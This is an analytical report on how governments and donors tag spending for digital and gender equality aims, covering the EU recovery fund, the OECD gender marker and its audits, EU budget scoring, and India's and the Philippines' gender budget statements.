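The European Court of Auditors found that the measure cost €368 million, 26 percent less than estimated. France still received the full agreed amount because the fund paid for results that governments had agreed in advance, not for costs. The tag continued to use the estimate.

The auditors' description of the measure doesn't mention AI. The innovation programme could have paid for AI tools, since the footnote to this type explicitly includes them, but the type and the coefficient would be the same with or without them. If the state had spent €50 million of the money on an AI system for processing benefit claims and €5 million on checking that system for errors, the tag would still show only €500 million for digital aims.

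Research money is even harder to trace. France used €428 million from the fund to increase the budget of its national research agency, which supports many fields, including digital technology. The auditors included this increase in their sample of digital measures. The measure's target was to raise the share of successful grant applications from 16 to 20 percent, regardless of subject, so the agency could meet it without funding any AI project.

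### What the auditors found

The European Court of Auditors concluded that governments had applied the tagging method correctly and that all 27 had reached the 20 percent minimum. Their digital shares ranged from 20 to 48 percent and averaged 26 percent. The auditors were more critical of the climate tag in the same fund, describing its method as more complex and likely to have produced overestimates.

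Correct tagging did not guarantee that the money went to anything digital. Denmark put €291 million, 76 percent of its digital money, into tax credits for companies that invested in digital assets or research. But Danish law did not require the investments to be digital, and the authorities could not tell which ones were. Without the tax credits, Denmark's digital share would have been below 12 percent, since no country's share exceeded 48 percent. Some of the investments must have been digital, so the real share was probably higher, but nobody can say whether it reached 20 percent.

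It is also impossible to say whether the other countries met the minimum in actual spending, because governments tagged their plans in advance using estimated costs, and the Commission did not track the actual cost of digital measures. Of the 27 measures the auditors examined, three cost far less than estimated. One of the countries with these measures had planned only slightly more than 20 percent for digital aims, and the auditors warned that its actual digital costs might fall short.

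The Brussels Times' *EU auditors decry lack of transparency in funding of pandemic recovery fund* reports that the auditors later criticised gaps in the traceability of the fund's spending as a whole. The amount the Commission had committed fell from €650 billion at the end of 2024 to €577 billion at the end of January 2026, so the €149.7 billion digital total is probably out of date.

The European Court of Auditors also criticised what governments chose to fund, and called the fund a missed opportunity for this reason. The regulation does not define the "digital transition" that the 20 percent was meant to support, or require governments to address their main weaknesses. Bulgaria ranked last in the EU for companies' use of digital technology but spent only 4 percent of its digital money on improving it. Estonia ranked first for digital public services and spent 47 percent of its digital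 money on them.

That criticism of the fund is fair, but it doesn't really apply to the tag, which measures how much money goes to digital projects, not whether they are the right ones. Countries could also meet their digital needs with other money. In Denmark and Luxembourg, for example, recovery funding was small compared with national spending in the same areas.

The Commission intended separate indicators, not the tag, to measure results, and the auditors found those indicators too general. One indicator counts companies that receive support to develop or adopt digital products. Italy reported 4,000 companies for a €500 million measure, while Romania reported fewer than ten for a €400 million measure on semiconductors. Adding the two gives about 4,000 companies, so the Romanian measure barely affects the total. Another indicator counts users of digital public services. It counts a person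 once for each service, so some countries reported more users than they had inhabitants.

None of the digital indicators covers research outside companies, so a university's work on AI would not appear in them. Digital research made up only 3 percent of the total, or about €4.5 billion, compared with about a third for digital public services. The EU's separate index of digital progress has an indicator for AI, but it is in a group that covers the technology businesses use.

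The Commission has acknowledged some of these weaknesses. According to the auditors, its mid-term evaluation found that the indicators did not cover all the investments in the plans, and that it was sometimes unclear which of the fund's objectives the reported progress related to.

### AI in the proposed rules for 2028–2034

The proposed Performance Regulation, which would apply one list of spending fields to the whole EU budget, names AI more prominently. The European Commission's *Intervention fields and indicators* (2025) includes the field "AI, data and robotics – deployment and scale-up". If the EU adopted the regulation, the Commission could add up spending in this field across programmes, although the total would also include robots and data-sharing projects that don't use AI.

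But the digital tag would not continue in its present form. The proposed list has three coefficients for climate and environment and one for social aims, but none for digital aims. The AI field has 0 percent in all four columns, so a €100 million AI project would appear as €100 million in its field but count towards none of these aims. The European Commission's proposed spending targets don't include a digital one either. *Expenditure tracking and performance framework* (2026), a presentation by DG MARE, the Commission's fisheries department, also leaves digital aims out of the principles that would apply across the budget.

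The digital chapter of the list has 15 fields, and none is for AI safety, AI testing or trustworthy AI. The only field that mentions testing is for digital twins, which are detailed computer models of things such as vehicles or the human body. Cybersecurity and supercomputing each have a field for "deployment and scale-up". A government that used EU money to set up an AI regulator might choose the field for digital policy and regulation, which would combine that spending with spending on every other kind of digital law.

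The indicators for the AI field mostly measure growth. They include the number of companies that have adopted European AI technologies, data centre capacity in megawatts, the size of the "AI-ready workforce" and the number of jobs. None of them counts safety tests, system failures or accidents. A project that spent a tenth of its budget on safety testing would look no better on these measures than one that spent nothing on it, and might look worse if the testing delayed its launch.

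Safety research would probably fall outside the AI field, since that field covers deployment. The European Commission's introduction to the proposal gives the example of a field for "frontier research, training of researchers, and research infrastructures". Its indicators would be the number of researchers supported and how often other researchers cite their work. A university grant for AI safety could be counted in this field, along with grants for astronomy or cell biology.

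## Gender equality markers in aid and in the EU budget

The OECD's gender equality marker for aid projects uses the same scores of 0, 1 and 2 as the Rio markers. A score of 1 or 2 depends on more than the donor's stated purpose, because since 2016 the OECD has also recommended minimum criteria for how donors plan and monitor a project. The EU adopted the three scores for its budget and added a fourth, 0*, for spending that might improve gender equality but hasn't been shown to.

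### What a project needs for each score

The latest handbook, published by the OECD (2025), keeps the original criteria and adds a casebook of difficult examples. The OECD's *Definition and minimum recommended criteria for the DAC gender equality policy marker* (2016) sets them out as a checklist:

| | Significant objective (1) | Principal objective (2) |
|---|---|---|
| Gender analysis | The donor has done one | The same |
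| Design | The findings informed the design, and the project follows a "do no harm" approach | The same |
| Objective | At least one explicit gender equality objective | Gender equality is the project's top-level ambition |
| Indicators | At least one gender-specific indicator, or a firm commitment to add one | Gender-specific indicators that track outcomes or impact |
| Data | Broken down by sex where applicable | The same |
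| Monitoring | A commitment to monitor and report the results for gender equality | The same |

A gender analysis examines how women's and men's roles, resources and needs differ where the project will operate. Donors should do one even for a project that scores 0, to make sure it doesn't worsen inequality. A project should meet all the criteria for its score, although the criteria are not binding on donors.

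The checklist makes scores easier to verify, because a reviewer can't observe a donor's motives but can look in the project file for an analysis, an objective and an indicator. The criteria also exclude projects that benefit women only incidentally. Scholarships that happen to go mostly to girls score 0, as does a project against alcoholism among men that might also reduce domestic violence. A project doesn't qualify just because half its beneficiaries are women. A metro line can score 1 if it is meant to serve women better, for example through safe lighting around the stations and shop space for businesses owned by women, but a railway with a gender analysis and no such aims or measures scores 0.

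An official could still satisfy the list by adding an analysis, an objective and an indicator to a project that otherwise stays the same. The OECD hopes to prevent this by having project managers apply the marker while they can still change the design. It also says that the marker does not measure results.

### Why the whole budget counts

Donors score each project as a whole, and the OECD counts the entire budget of any project that scores 1 or 2. This is because a simple procedure encourages donors to screen more of their projects.

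The handbook's example is a $1.5 million programme to modernise schools. It pays for refurbished classrooms, computers and dormitories for female students. The dormitories cost $200,000 and are included to promote girls' education.

| Score | Amount if the donor scores the whole programme | Amount if the donor scores each part |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | $0 | $200,000 |
| Significant | $1,500,000 | $0 |
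| Total | $1,500,000 | $200,000 |

Scoring the parts separately cuts the total by 87 percent. It also classifies $200,000 as spending with gender equality as a principal objective, even though the programme's main purpose is something else. Two donors with identical programmes could therefore report very different figures, which is why the OECD insists that everyone score whole projects.

The rule makes donors' figures comparable, but the smaller total is closer to what the programme spends on gender equality. Applying a 40 percent coefficient, as many donors do for climate, would still give $600,000, three times the cost of the dormitories.

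The gap can be much wider. The casebook includes a programme to build eight solar power plants in Guyana, with funding from Norway, that spends 1 percent of its budget on training women to install solar panels. The OECD gives the whole programme a score of 1, because the criteria set no minimum share. The OECD also applies its own criteria generously, since the checklist requires a completed gender analysis and the programme had only planned one.

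In the same handbook, the OECD says donors may choose not to mark a large infrastructure project if only a few of its activities concern gender equality, and that the choice should depend on the "ambition and quality" of that work. One careful official could therefore give a $100 million power project a 0 while another gave it a 1, and the total would differ by $100 million.

Donors can also raise a project's score by adding activities that promote gender equality. A hydropower plant in Tajikistan went from 0 to 1 after the German development bank KfW and the local operator agreed to finance engineering scholarships for women. The OECD recommends this approach for energy projects. Unlike relabelling, it funds real activity, but a fairly small addition can bring the cost of a whole power plant into the gender equality total.

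The OECD does not let donors change the score of a project they have already reported, though a new phase can get a new score. Finland's support for Vietnam's weather service, for example, scored 0 in its first phase and 1 in its third, when 12 percent of the budget went to gender equality. If donors follow it, this rule prevents the kind of relabelling that researchers found in Australia's climate aid.

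### Why a 2 is not better than a 1

The OECD stresses that a principal score is not by definition better than a significant one, and gives two farm advice projects as examples. In the first, the donor learns that most farmers in an area are women whom advisers have neglected, and creates a project for them, which scores 2 (principal). In the second, the donor wants to increase crop production and adds a credit scheme for women after a gender analysis, so the project scores 1 (significant). The score depends on why the donor funded the project, not on how many people benefit, so the second project could easily help more women than the first.

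The OECD also wants donors both to fund dedicated projects and to build gender equality into everything else, which is known as gender mainstreaming. Mainstreamed projects usually score 1. If donors treated 2 as the top grade, they would have a reason to inflate their scores and less reason to consider women when planning projects such as roads.

Henningsson (2020), in *The devil is in the details*, an article for the ONE Campaign, argued that projects dedicated to gender equality have more potential impact than projects with a significant score. The article called it concerning that dedicated projects received only $5.0 billion in 2018, compared with $39.1 billion for those with a significant score. It gives no evidence about impact, but a total made up mostly of projects with a significant score can grow a lot without much new money for gender equality itself.

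### Oxfam's check of 72 projects

In *Are They Really Gender Equality Projects?*, written for the charity Oxfam, Grabowski and Essick (2020) tested whether projects that donors present as promoting gender equality meet the OECD's criteria. They examined at least ten projects from each of seven donors: the main aid agencies of Britain, Canada, France, Sweden and the United States, plus the European Commission and the World Bank. The projects came from sectors such as health, farming and energy. Grabowski and Essick generally started with the largest marked project in a sector since 2017 and moved to the next largest if they couldn't find documents. The 72 projects were worth more than $6.28 billion in total.

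The World Bank doesn't report OECD marker scores, so the researchers took its projects from the Bank's gender website. They then turned the OECD's criteria for a score of 1 into seven yes-or-no questions and applied them to every project, including those scored 2. A single mention in any public document was enough for a yes.

| Question | Projects that passed |
|---|---|
| Is there a gender analysis, or a reference to one? | 72% |
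| Does the design reflect its findings, or address different needs or inequalities? | 79% |
| Do the documents mention avoiding harm? | 21% |
| Is there a gender equality objective? | 57% |
| Is there a gender-specific indicator? | 54% |
| Are data broken down by gender where applicable? | 51% |
| Has the project assessed its results for gender equality, or does it plan to? | 47% |

Only two projects passed all seven: a British-funded programme for rural livelihoods in Burma and a World Bank project for rural women in Afghanistan. The average was 3.8.

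This result is poor partly because only about 15 projects passed the question about harm. But removing that question would not raise the pass rate much. Only 13 projects passed six or more of the seven questions, so at most 13, or 18 percent, could have passed the other six.

More seriously, the researchers found no gender equality objective in the public documents for 43 percent of the projects. The OECD requires an explicit objective for any score above 0, so unless the donors had stated one in unpublished documents, they should have scored these projects 0.

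Grabowski and Essick also checked whether gender equality was each project's main objective, and concluded that 17 of the 72 projects had the wrong score. Of the 36 projects that donors had scored as principal, 14 (39 percent) should have had a lower score. Three of the 36 scored as significant (8 percent) should have been principal.

The figure of 17 is probably too low. The check only distinguished scores of 1 ("significant") from scores of 2, so a project scored "significant" passed even if it had no gender objective. The researchers also assigned the World Bank's scores themselves, based on each project's main objective, so those projects could not fail. Excluding the Bank's ten or so projects raises the error rate from 24 to about 27 percent.

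Missing documents have the opposite effect. A donor may have done a gender analysis without publishing it, and the researchers thought this could have lowered the scores for Canada and France. They doubted that more openness would change most scores. Britain's results support this view. It had the highest transparency rating of the seven donors, yet its projects met only 70 percent of the criteria on average. France had the lowest transparency rating, and its projects averaged 36 percent.

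The sample is also small and limited to large projects, whose documents may give gender less attention. The study included no project visits, so it can't show whether staff did more or less than the documents described. It is good evidence that donors often fail to document what the marker requires, but it can't establish an error rate for all gender-marked aid.

Projects scored 2, which have gender equality as their main objective, met 73 percent of the criteria, while those scored 1 met 45 percent. Projects scored 2 therefore seem to be better planned in this respect, though the study did not measure what either group achieved.

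### Further signs of inconsistent scoring

A few months after Oxfam's study, Henningsson reported a cruder test on a larger set of projects. Words such as "woman", "gender" or "maternal" appeared in the titles or descriptions of only 59 percent of the projects that donors had scored as principal. The search used only English words and has the usual weakness of relying on short descriptions. Still, it is odd for a description not to mention women or gender if they are the reason the project exists.

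Donors also differ in how strictly they score. In 2018 Norway marked 35 percent of its aid for gender equality, compared with a donor average of 44 percent, and attributed the difference to its stricter reading of the rules. A donor's rank may therefore partly reflect how leniently it scores.

The EU screened all its aid in 2016 and 2017 but left 26 percent, or $4.8 billion, unscreened in 2018. Most of the unscreened money went to energy, banking and transport, where the EU appears to have given most projects a 0 the year before. Leaving this aid unscreened raises the share of screened aid that is marked as supporting gender equality.

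### The auditors' criticism of the EU budget in 2021

The EU had no common method for tracking spending on gender equality in its wider budget until a few years ago. The European Court of Auditors' *Gender mainstreaming in the EU budget* (2021) examined spending from 2014 onwards and concluded that the Commission had not kept its promise to promote equality throughout the budget. Of 58 spending programmes, 34 published some information on gender, but only ten of these estimated the amount involved. The departments used different methods, so nobody could add the estimates together.

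The European Institute for Gender Equality (EIGE), an EU agency, had already developed a tracking system in 2019, and several member states had tested it. The Commission strongly advised EIGE not to publish the system, and set up its own group on the subject without involving the agency. The Commission replied to the auditors that it had taken EIGE's publications into account and had asked for the agency's advice once its own ideas were further advanced.

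The auditors also called direct payments to farmers "gender-blind". In Sweden, women made up 16 percent of applicants in 2019 but received 7 percent of the money. The payments depend on land, and women tend to have smaller farms. The Commission replied that gender has no effect on who is eligible. That is a fair reply to a charge of discrimination, but the auditors' complaint was that nobody had analysed the effects.

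The Commission accepted the auditors' main recommendation, a tracking system for all EU programmes. It only partly accepted the recommendation to report annually on the whole budget, because it planned to introduce the method gradually. It agreed to consider a spending target for gender equality once it had enough experience with the system.

### The EU's four scores

The European Commission's method uses the OECD's three scores and adds a fourth, 0*. The Commission first used it in preparing the 2023 budget, then applied it to 2021 and 2022. The Commission's *Gender equality mainstreaming* describes 0* as the score for spending that has the potential to contribute to gender equality. A score of 0 means that the spending has no significant bearing on gender equality.

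The European Parliament's *2024 budget* (2025), a resolution on how the method has worked, lists the shares the Commission first published for each year. The bottom row gives the Commission's later reassessment of all four years.

| Year | Budget commitments | Score 2 | Score 1 | Score 0* | Score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | €352 billion | 1% | 3% | 95% | 1% |
| 2022 | €321 billion | 2% | 9% | 73% | 16% |
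| 2023 | €427 billion | 2% | 9% | 20% | 69% |
| 2024 | €195 billion | 3% | 17% | 16% | 65% |
| 2021–2024, reassessed | €1,295 billion | 2% | 10% | 5% | 83% |

At first the Commission evidently used 0* for almost anything it had not yet assessed. The OECD would leave such items blank, which gives a less flattering picture than calling them potentially helpful. The yearly figures put about €685 billion at 0*, but the revised ones put only about €65 billion there. Meanwhile, the amount with a score of 1 or 2 rose from €134.6 billion to €158.4 billion. So of the roughly €620 billion that the Commission moved out of 0*, only about €24 billion, or 4 percent, ended up counting towards gender equality, and the rest was rescored as 0. These amounts are approximate because the published percentages are rounded and the Commission may have revised other scores too.

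Farm policy was one of the main programmes to change score. The Commission had scored it 0* in earlier reports, but in 2024 it divided farm spending since 2021 between scores of 1 and 0.

The €158.4 billion, or 12 percent of the budget, includes the full value of everything with a score of 1. If the Commission applied the 40 percent coefficient it uses for climate to that spending, the share would be about 6 percent (2 + 0.40 × 10). The gender and climate percentages are therefore not comparable.

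Comparisons between years are also risky. The amount of EU budget money that scored 1 or 2 fell from €48 billion to €38 billion in 2024, but its share of the budget rose to 19.5 percent because budget commitments shrank by more than half. The European Commission called the rise in the share a "significant increase". It acknowledges the fall in the amount and attributes it mainly to the end of new commitments under the pandemic recovery fund. The European Parliament sees little value in comparing the yearly results because the early data were poor.

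### Parliament's objections

In its resolution of November 2025, the European Parliament called the method useful but limited. It objected that the scores miss indirect effects and that there is no negative score for spending that harms gender equality. Parliament misleadingly presents the second gap as a departure from the OECD's marker. The OECD has no negative score either, though it does have a requirement to avoid harm.

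Parliament also regretted that the Commission assigns scores after it has designed the programmes, too late to influence the design. The Commission had partly addressed this a few months earlier, when it said that its updated guidelines would have officials consider the effects on gender equality when they assess future spending programmes in advance. A new rule also requires programmes to break down their performance data by gender where appropriate.

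Members of Parliament disagreed about how much to require. The committee's draft, the European Parliament's *Report on the 2024 budget* (2025), asked for a "legally binding" minimum share of the budget for spending with a score of 2. The adopted resolution kept the minimum share but dropped the words "legally binding", and added a warning that the method should not discourage investment in strategic sectors where one gender predominates, such as defence.

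### EIGE on the rules proposed for 2028–2034

The proposed Performance Regulation would keep the scores 0, 1 and 2 and abolish 0*. In its 2026 analysis *Making the next EU budget work for gender equality and women's rights*, EIGE accepts that this would simplify reporting but warns that officials who lack evidence would have to choose between claiming a benefit and denying one. It recommends bringing back an intermediate score.

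The Commission's reassessment weakens the case for 0*, since nearly all the spending that left the category was rescored as 0. A temporary label could be useful if officials had to replace it by a fixed date and nobody counted it in the meantime. Leaving unassessed items blank, as the OECD does, would serve the same purpose without suggesting that they probably help.

EIGE's strongest objection is that the proposal has no minimum criteria. An official could give a measure a score of 1 without a gender analysis, an explicit objective or a check for harm. For the national and regional plans, governments would have to justify their scores and explain how their activities promote gender equality, but the explanation for an entire plan could be no longer than 5,000 characters, or about two pages.

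The proposal would also link the top score to categories of spending. It lists gender equality as the principal objective of 15 of its 543 intervention fields, four of which concern renovation and construction. One covers the deep renovation of buildings such as preschools and care centres. Better insulation doesn't create new childcare places, which would help parents, especially mothers, to take paid work. The field's indicators measure energy use, climate resilience and the number of users by gender. EIGE would lower the field's score to 1, but that still looks generous, because the OECD's criteria would require an explicit gender equality objective even for a 1.

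The purpose of another field, for "inclusive gender equality policies", clearly fits, but its only indicator is the number of actions, which doesn't show whether a policy succeeded.

EIGE also criticises the proposal's narrow scope. Gender equality rules would apply only to a list of programmes that leaves out the EU's transport and energy infrastructure fund and its nuclear research programme, among others. The Commission says the excluded programmes are technical or regulatory and have no significant bearing on gender equality. EIGE replies that nuclear research, for example, could help bring more women into science. That is plausible for training grants but less so for another excluded programme, which would help dismantle a nuclear power plant in Lithuania.

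Gender equality would also have no spending target, unlike climate and environment, and unlike social aims, which would get at least 14 percent of the national and regional plans. EIGE regards this as a sign that gender equality remains the EU's weakest budget-wide priority. EUobserver's *Gender equality least-included goal in EU budget, auditors find* reports that in 2022 the Court of Auditors reached a similar conclusion about the current budget. A target would give gender equality more weight, but without minimum criteria, governments could meet it by giving more measures a score of 1.

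The Commission could still add criteria without changing the proposed law, because the regulation would allow it to issue technical guidance on the scores. It already has a model in its foreign aid guide, *Integrating Gender Equality in EU Actions*, which sets minimum criteria for a score of 1 and tells officials to base every project on a gender analysis, carrying one out before the design begins if none exists.

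## National gender budget statements in India and the Philippines

India and the Philippines both report how much of their domestic budgets goes to gender equality. Indian ministries estimate what share of each scheme's money is for women and girls. Philippine agencies instead score how well they have planned a project with gender in mind, and the score determines how much of the project's budget they may count as gender spending. Philippine law also requires every agency to devote at least 5 percent of its budget to gender and development.

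### India's three-part statement

India has published a Gender Budget Statement with its annual budget since 2005–06. Nine ministries took part in the first year. By 2025–26, 49 ministries and departments and five territories did, according to Bhanumurthy, Hazarika and Chakravarty (2026), in *Reimagining Gender Budgeting Framework in India*. The latest statement, in India's Ministry of Finance's *Expenditure Profile 2026-2027* (2026), sorts schemes into three parts:

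| Part | Share of the scheme meant for women and girls | Amount counted, 2026–27 | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | ₹1,077 billion | 21.5% |
| B | 30–99% | ₹3,634 billion | 72.6% |
| C | Below 30% | ₹298 billion | 5.9% |
| Total | | ₹5,009 billion | 100% |

India's gender budget totals 9.4 percent of the central government's planned spending. Part C is a recent addition. Before it was introduced, ministries left out any scheme with less than 30 percent of its funds for women. Newslaundry's *Gender budget gets 19% more, but health, nutrition remain underfunded* (2024) described Part C's introduction as a move towards a more inclusive gender budget, but called for better tracking of the money.

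In Parts B and C, ministries count only the women's share of a scheme, whereas the OECD's gender marker counts the whole budget of any project that qualifies. The Indian method is more precise in principle, but ministries often set the shares by convention. The five largest school programmes in Part B have a combined budget of ₹785 billion, which the finance ministry also lists in its statement on spending for children. In the gender statement, the education ministry counts exactly 30 percent of each programme's budget, the minimum for Part B. Yet Bhanumurthy and colleagues report that girls enrol in school at about the same rate as boys. If the ministry counted half of each budget, the gender total would rise by ₹157 billion.

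A change in how a ministry counts spending can also be mistaken for a change in policy. In the 2025–26 budget, the ministry counted half of the ₹125 billion for school meals toward the gender budget. A year later, the meals budget rose to ₹127.5 billion, but the ministry counted only 30 percent of it. The gender budget for school meals therefore fell by 39 percent, from ₹62.5 billion to ₹38.3 billion.

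Each ministry is supposed to have a Gender Budget Cell, a unit that analyses how its programmes affect women. Bhanumurthy and colleagues found that many of these units don't meet regularly, have no analysts of their own and rarely review how a scheme is designed. They conclude that gender budgeting in India remains mostly a way of classifying spending.

The same problem makes Indian states hard to compare. Gujarat reports 43 percent of its spending as gender-related and Kerala 2 percent. A gap that wide is probably due more to what each state counts than to how much it allocates, though Bhanumurthy and colleagues suggest that states with stronger institutions tend to allocate larger shares.

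### A housing scheme counted in full

The most disputed item in the statement is Pradhan Mantri Awaas Yojana–Gramin (PMAY-G), which helps poor rural households build a permanent house. The 2026–27 statement lists all of the scheme's ₹526 billion in Part A, almost half of that part's total.

The Centre for Policy Research's *Pradhan Mantri Awaas Yojana Gramin* (2023) contrasted this with the scheme's record on ownership. Asked about the discrepancy in parliament, the government gave the figures behind it in India's Ministry of Rural Development's *Houses Sanctioned for Women under PMAY-G* (2023):

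| Owner of the house | Houses sanctioned by March 2023 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A woman alone | 7.4 million | 26% |
| Wife and husband jointly | 12.6 million | 44% |
| Others | 8.5 million | 30% |

In December 2024 a member of parliament asked the finance ministry whether the rural housing scheme PMAY-G belonged in Part A, and what the government would do to avoid inflated statements. The ministry replied in *Gender Budget Statement* (2024) that the rural development department had placed the scheme there because, since 2022–23, the government had instructed states to approve all PMAY-G houses in the names of women. The ministry offered training and technical support to other ministries but proposed no change to the classification.

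The instruction is looser than that answer implies. Lokmat Times reported that it allows joint ownership and lets officials add a woman as secondary owner of a house already approved in a man's name. The rural development ministry confirmed in *Applications Received under PMAY-G* (2026) that the guidelines still allow houses in the joint names of wife and husband.

There is a good case for counting some of this money in the statement. Bhanumurthy and colleagues point out that Indian women own less property than men, and that a secure house can give a woman more bargaining power in her family and reduce her exposure to violence. But men and boys live in the houses too, and husbands own a share of many of them, so this argument doesn't justify counting all of it.

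One alternative would be to count a jointly owned house as half a woman's. On the 2023 figures, women's share would be 26 percent plus half of 44 percent, or 48 percent. The scheme would then move to Part B and count for about ₹253 billion instead of ₹526 billion, which would cut Part A by almost half and the overall total by about 5 percent. The true share for new houses may be higher, because the 2023 figures cover houses since 2016, most of which predate the instruction. Lokmat Times later reported that 73 percent of completed houses had a woman among the owners.

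The urban housing scheme, also in Part A, has a better record. According to figures given to the Rajya Sabha (2024), the upper house of parliament, women alone owned 47 percent of the houses with a reported owner, couples owned 37 percent jointly, and men alone owned 16 percent. Together, the urban and rural schemes account for 69 percent of Part A in 2026–27, so the part of the statement reserved for schemes entirely for women consists mostly of housing for families.

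### The Philippine 5 percent rule

Under a Philippine law called the Magna Carta of Women, every national agency draws up an annual gender and development plan with a budget of at least 5 percent of its total appropriations. Agencies submit their plans to the Philippine Commission on Women, which sets out the current rules in *Memorandum Circular No. 2025-06* (2025). The commission doesn't endorse plans that fall below the 5 percent minimum. The minimum applies to an agency as a whole, so a regional office can spend less if the rest of the agency makes up for it. An agency's subject area doesn't exempt it. Under *PCW-NEDA-DBM Joint Circular No. 2012-01* (2012), even the budget department and the state auditor have to prepare plans.

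An agency can reach 5 percent in two ways. It can pay for activities that address a gender issue directly, such as a programme against child marriage. Ordinary salaries, office supplies and utility bills count only if the agency shows that they directly support such activities. The agency can also score a large existing programme on a checklist and count part of the programme's budget, which the rules call attribution.

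Attribution is the much easier route, because the agency has already budgeted for the programme. The commission "strongly" encourages agencies to use attribution to make sure they comply. It gave similar advice in its rules for the previous year, *PCW Memorandum Circular No. 2024-03* (2024).

### How points become pesos

The checklists come from the National Economic and Development Authority's *Harmonized Gender and Development Guidelines* (2010), now in a third edition. They include a general version and others for particular sectors. Officials answer "no", "partly yes" or "yes" to questions about how they identified and designed the project. The *Guide for Accomplishing the GAD Checklists* (2021) explains how to add up the answers. In an element with two questions, for example, a "yes" is worth 1 point and a "partly yes" half a point, so the element can earn up to 2 points. A whole project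 can earn up to 20 points, according to training slides from the Philippine Commission on Women.

The current rules have no bands. The agency converts the score into a percentage and may count that percentage of the project's budget, provided the project has at least 4 points:

amount counted = project budget × (score ÷ 20)

A hypothetical agency with a budget of 4 billion pesos must devote 200 million to gender and development. It has no activities aimed directly at that goal, but it runs an irrigation programme that costs 500 million pesos.

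| Score | Share counted | Amount counted |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 0% | 0 |
| 4 | 20% | 100 million pesos |
| 7.5 | 37.5% | 187.5 million pesos |
| 8 | 40% | 200 million pesos |
| 20 | 100% | 500 million pesos |

Suppose officials first give the programme 7.5 points, which leaves the agency 12.5 million pesos short. If they then change one of the two "partly yes" answers in one element to "yes", the score rises to 8 and the agency reaches its minimum. They might have earned the half point by consulting women farmers about where the canals should go, which could improve the programme a great deal, or by finding the minutes of an old meeting. The agency counts another 12.5 million pesos in both cases, whatever the improvement cost.

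The formula uses a planning score to set the share of a programme's budget that counts as gender spending. A programme with 8 points doesn't necessarily spend 40 percent of its budget on gender equality, and one with 20 points can count in full even if most of its money is spent on concrete. The advantage over a three-value marker is that every improvement in planning raises the amount counted, so an agency has a reason to keep improving a project after it qualifies. The exception is the threshold of 4 points, where half a point raises the amount counted for the irrigation programme from zero to 100 million pesos.

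Large programmes also make the 5 percent minimum easy to meet. If one programme takes up a quarter of an agency's budget, the lowest qualifying score is enough:

0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05

The agency would have met its legal minimum with a programme that earned only a fifth of the available points, and without funding any activity specifically for gender equality.

The main safeguard is the documentation agencies have to provide. For 2026 budgets, they must justify the score for each item and submit signed evidence, such as the project design or a record of consultations that shows how many women and men attended. The commission can return a plan if the evidence is missing. Agencies could ask it to reconsider a rejected plan twice for 2025, but only once for 2026. They can't avoid the paperwork by tagging nothing, as many did with climate tags, because they still have to reach 5 percent.

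Agencies must also give their signed plans to the Commission on Audit, the state auditor, normally within five working days of endorsement. At the end of the year they report what they did, under rules the women's commission set out most recently in *PCW Memorandum Circular No. 2025-09* (2025). An auditor can check whether an agency spent the money and held the consultations it claimed. The percentage itself is harder to check because it doesn't correspond to any identifiable part of the project's spending.

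The commission seems to recognise that the system rewards activity more than results. For the 2025 budgets, it had 15 agencies, including the departments of agriculture and defence, test a new planning form intended to focus on impact.

### Whether the statements change spending

India's gender budget has grown from 2.8 percent of central government spending in 2005–06 to 9.4 percent in 2026–27. Global Good Alliance's *Unveiling Gendered Mainstreaming in Public Policy* puts it at 5.5 percent in 2014–15, so much of the growth is fairly recent. The total also grows when a ministry lists a scheme it was already funding, so the increase is strong evidence for gender budgeting only if the extra money is new.

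The largest recent increase in India's gender budget came mostly from counting an existing scheme that the previous year's budget had left out. Policy Circle's *Rhetoric and reality* reported that the total rose by 37.3 percent in the 2025–26 budget, which works out at about ₹1,220 billion. Nearly nine tenths of that is the ₹1,076 billion that the finance ministry's *Gender Budget* statement includes for a scheme that gives free grain to poor households. The column for the previous year's budget is blank for this scheme, although the same statement shows that the women's share of its spending was ₹1,015 billion in 2023–24. Women receive a large part of the grain, so the ministry may well be right to include the scheme, but including it didn't give them any more grain.

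Part A is a better guide to changes in priorities, despite the housing schemes, because a ministry can't enlarge it just by claiming a share of a general programme. Planned spending in Part A fell from ₹1,124 billion in 2024–25 to ₹1,077 billion in 2026–27. Most of that fall probably comes from moving schemes elsewhere, since the finance ministry's restated 2025–26 figure for Part A was ₹33 billion lower than the original. Planned spending on schemes classed as wholly for women was therefore roughly flat over two years, before adjusting for inflation, while the gender budget as a whole grew by about half.

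Actual spending gives a less favourable picture than the plans. In February 2026 the government announced that the gender budget had risen by 11.55 percent, from 8.86 to 9.37 percent of the total budget, as reported in News On AIR's *Gender Budget allocation rises to Rs 5.01 lakh crore* (2026). Both percentages are for planned spending. By then the finance ministry had already revised its estimates for 2025–26:

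| | Original 2025–26 budget | Revised estimate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part A | ₹1,023 billion | ₹721 billion | −29% |
| Part B | ₹3,225 billion | ₹3,033 billion | −6% |
| Part C | ₹243 billion | ₹225 billion | −7% |
| Whole gender budget | ₹4,490 billion | ₹3,979 billion | −11% |
| All central government spending | ₹50,653 billion | ₹49,648 billion | −2% |

In the revised figures, the gender budget fell from 8.86 to 8.0 percent of spending. Being in the gender budget evidently did not protect a scheme from cuts. Housing accounts for much of the shortfall in Part A, but funding for Mission Shakti, the women's ministry's main programme for women's safety and empowerment, also fell from ₹31.5 billion to ₹20 billion.

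These comparisons show that the headline total is a poor measure of a gender statement's effect, because the total depends on classifications that the statement introduced. They leave open whether ministries would have spent even less on women without the statement.

Evidence about women's lives avoids that problem, though it is harder to connect to the budget. Bhanumurthy and colleagues point out that India fell from 129th to 131st in the World Economic Forum's ranking of gender gaps between 2024 and 2025, even as the gender budget grew. This is weak evidence against gender budgeting, because a country can fall two places when others improve, and the ranking also covers things like the number of women in parliament, which spending on school meals and housing won't change in a year.

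Their wider review is more balanced. Girls' education and maternal health have improved, partly in line with government spending on them. Women's employment has risen sharply since 2017–18, but much of the rise is in unpaid family work and self-employment, often because households need the income. Progress on equal pay, property ownership and safety has been slow and uneven. Few schemes publish separate results for women and men, so it is hard to tell how much the spending contributed.

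Bhanumurthy and colleagues also surveyed PMAY-G households in Andhra Pradesh and Rajasthan, and again found that women with new houses had gained time, privacy and safety, but that this had not led to more paid work or higher incomes. Asked what would help, the women named skills, access to finance, easier travel and better nutrition. The researchers therefore want the Gender Budget Cells to find out what women still lack after a scheme has delivered its houses or water taps, and to plan the next year's spending accordingly.

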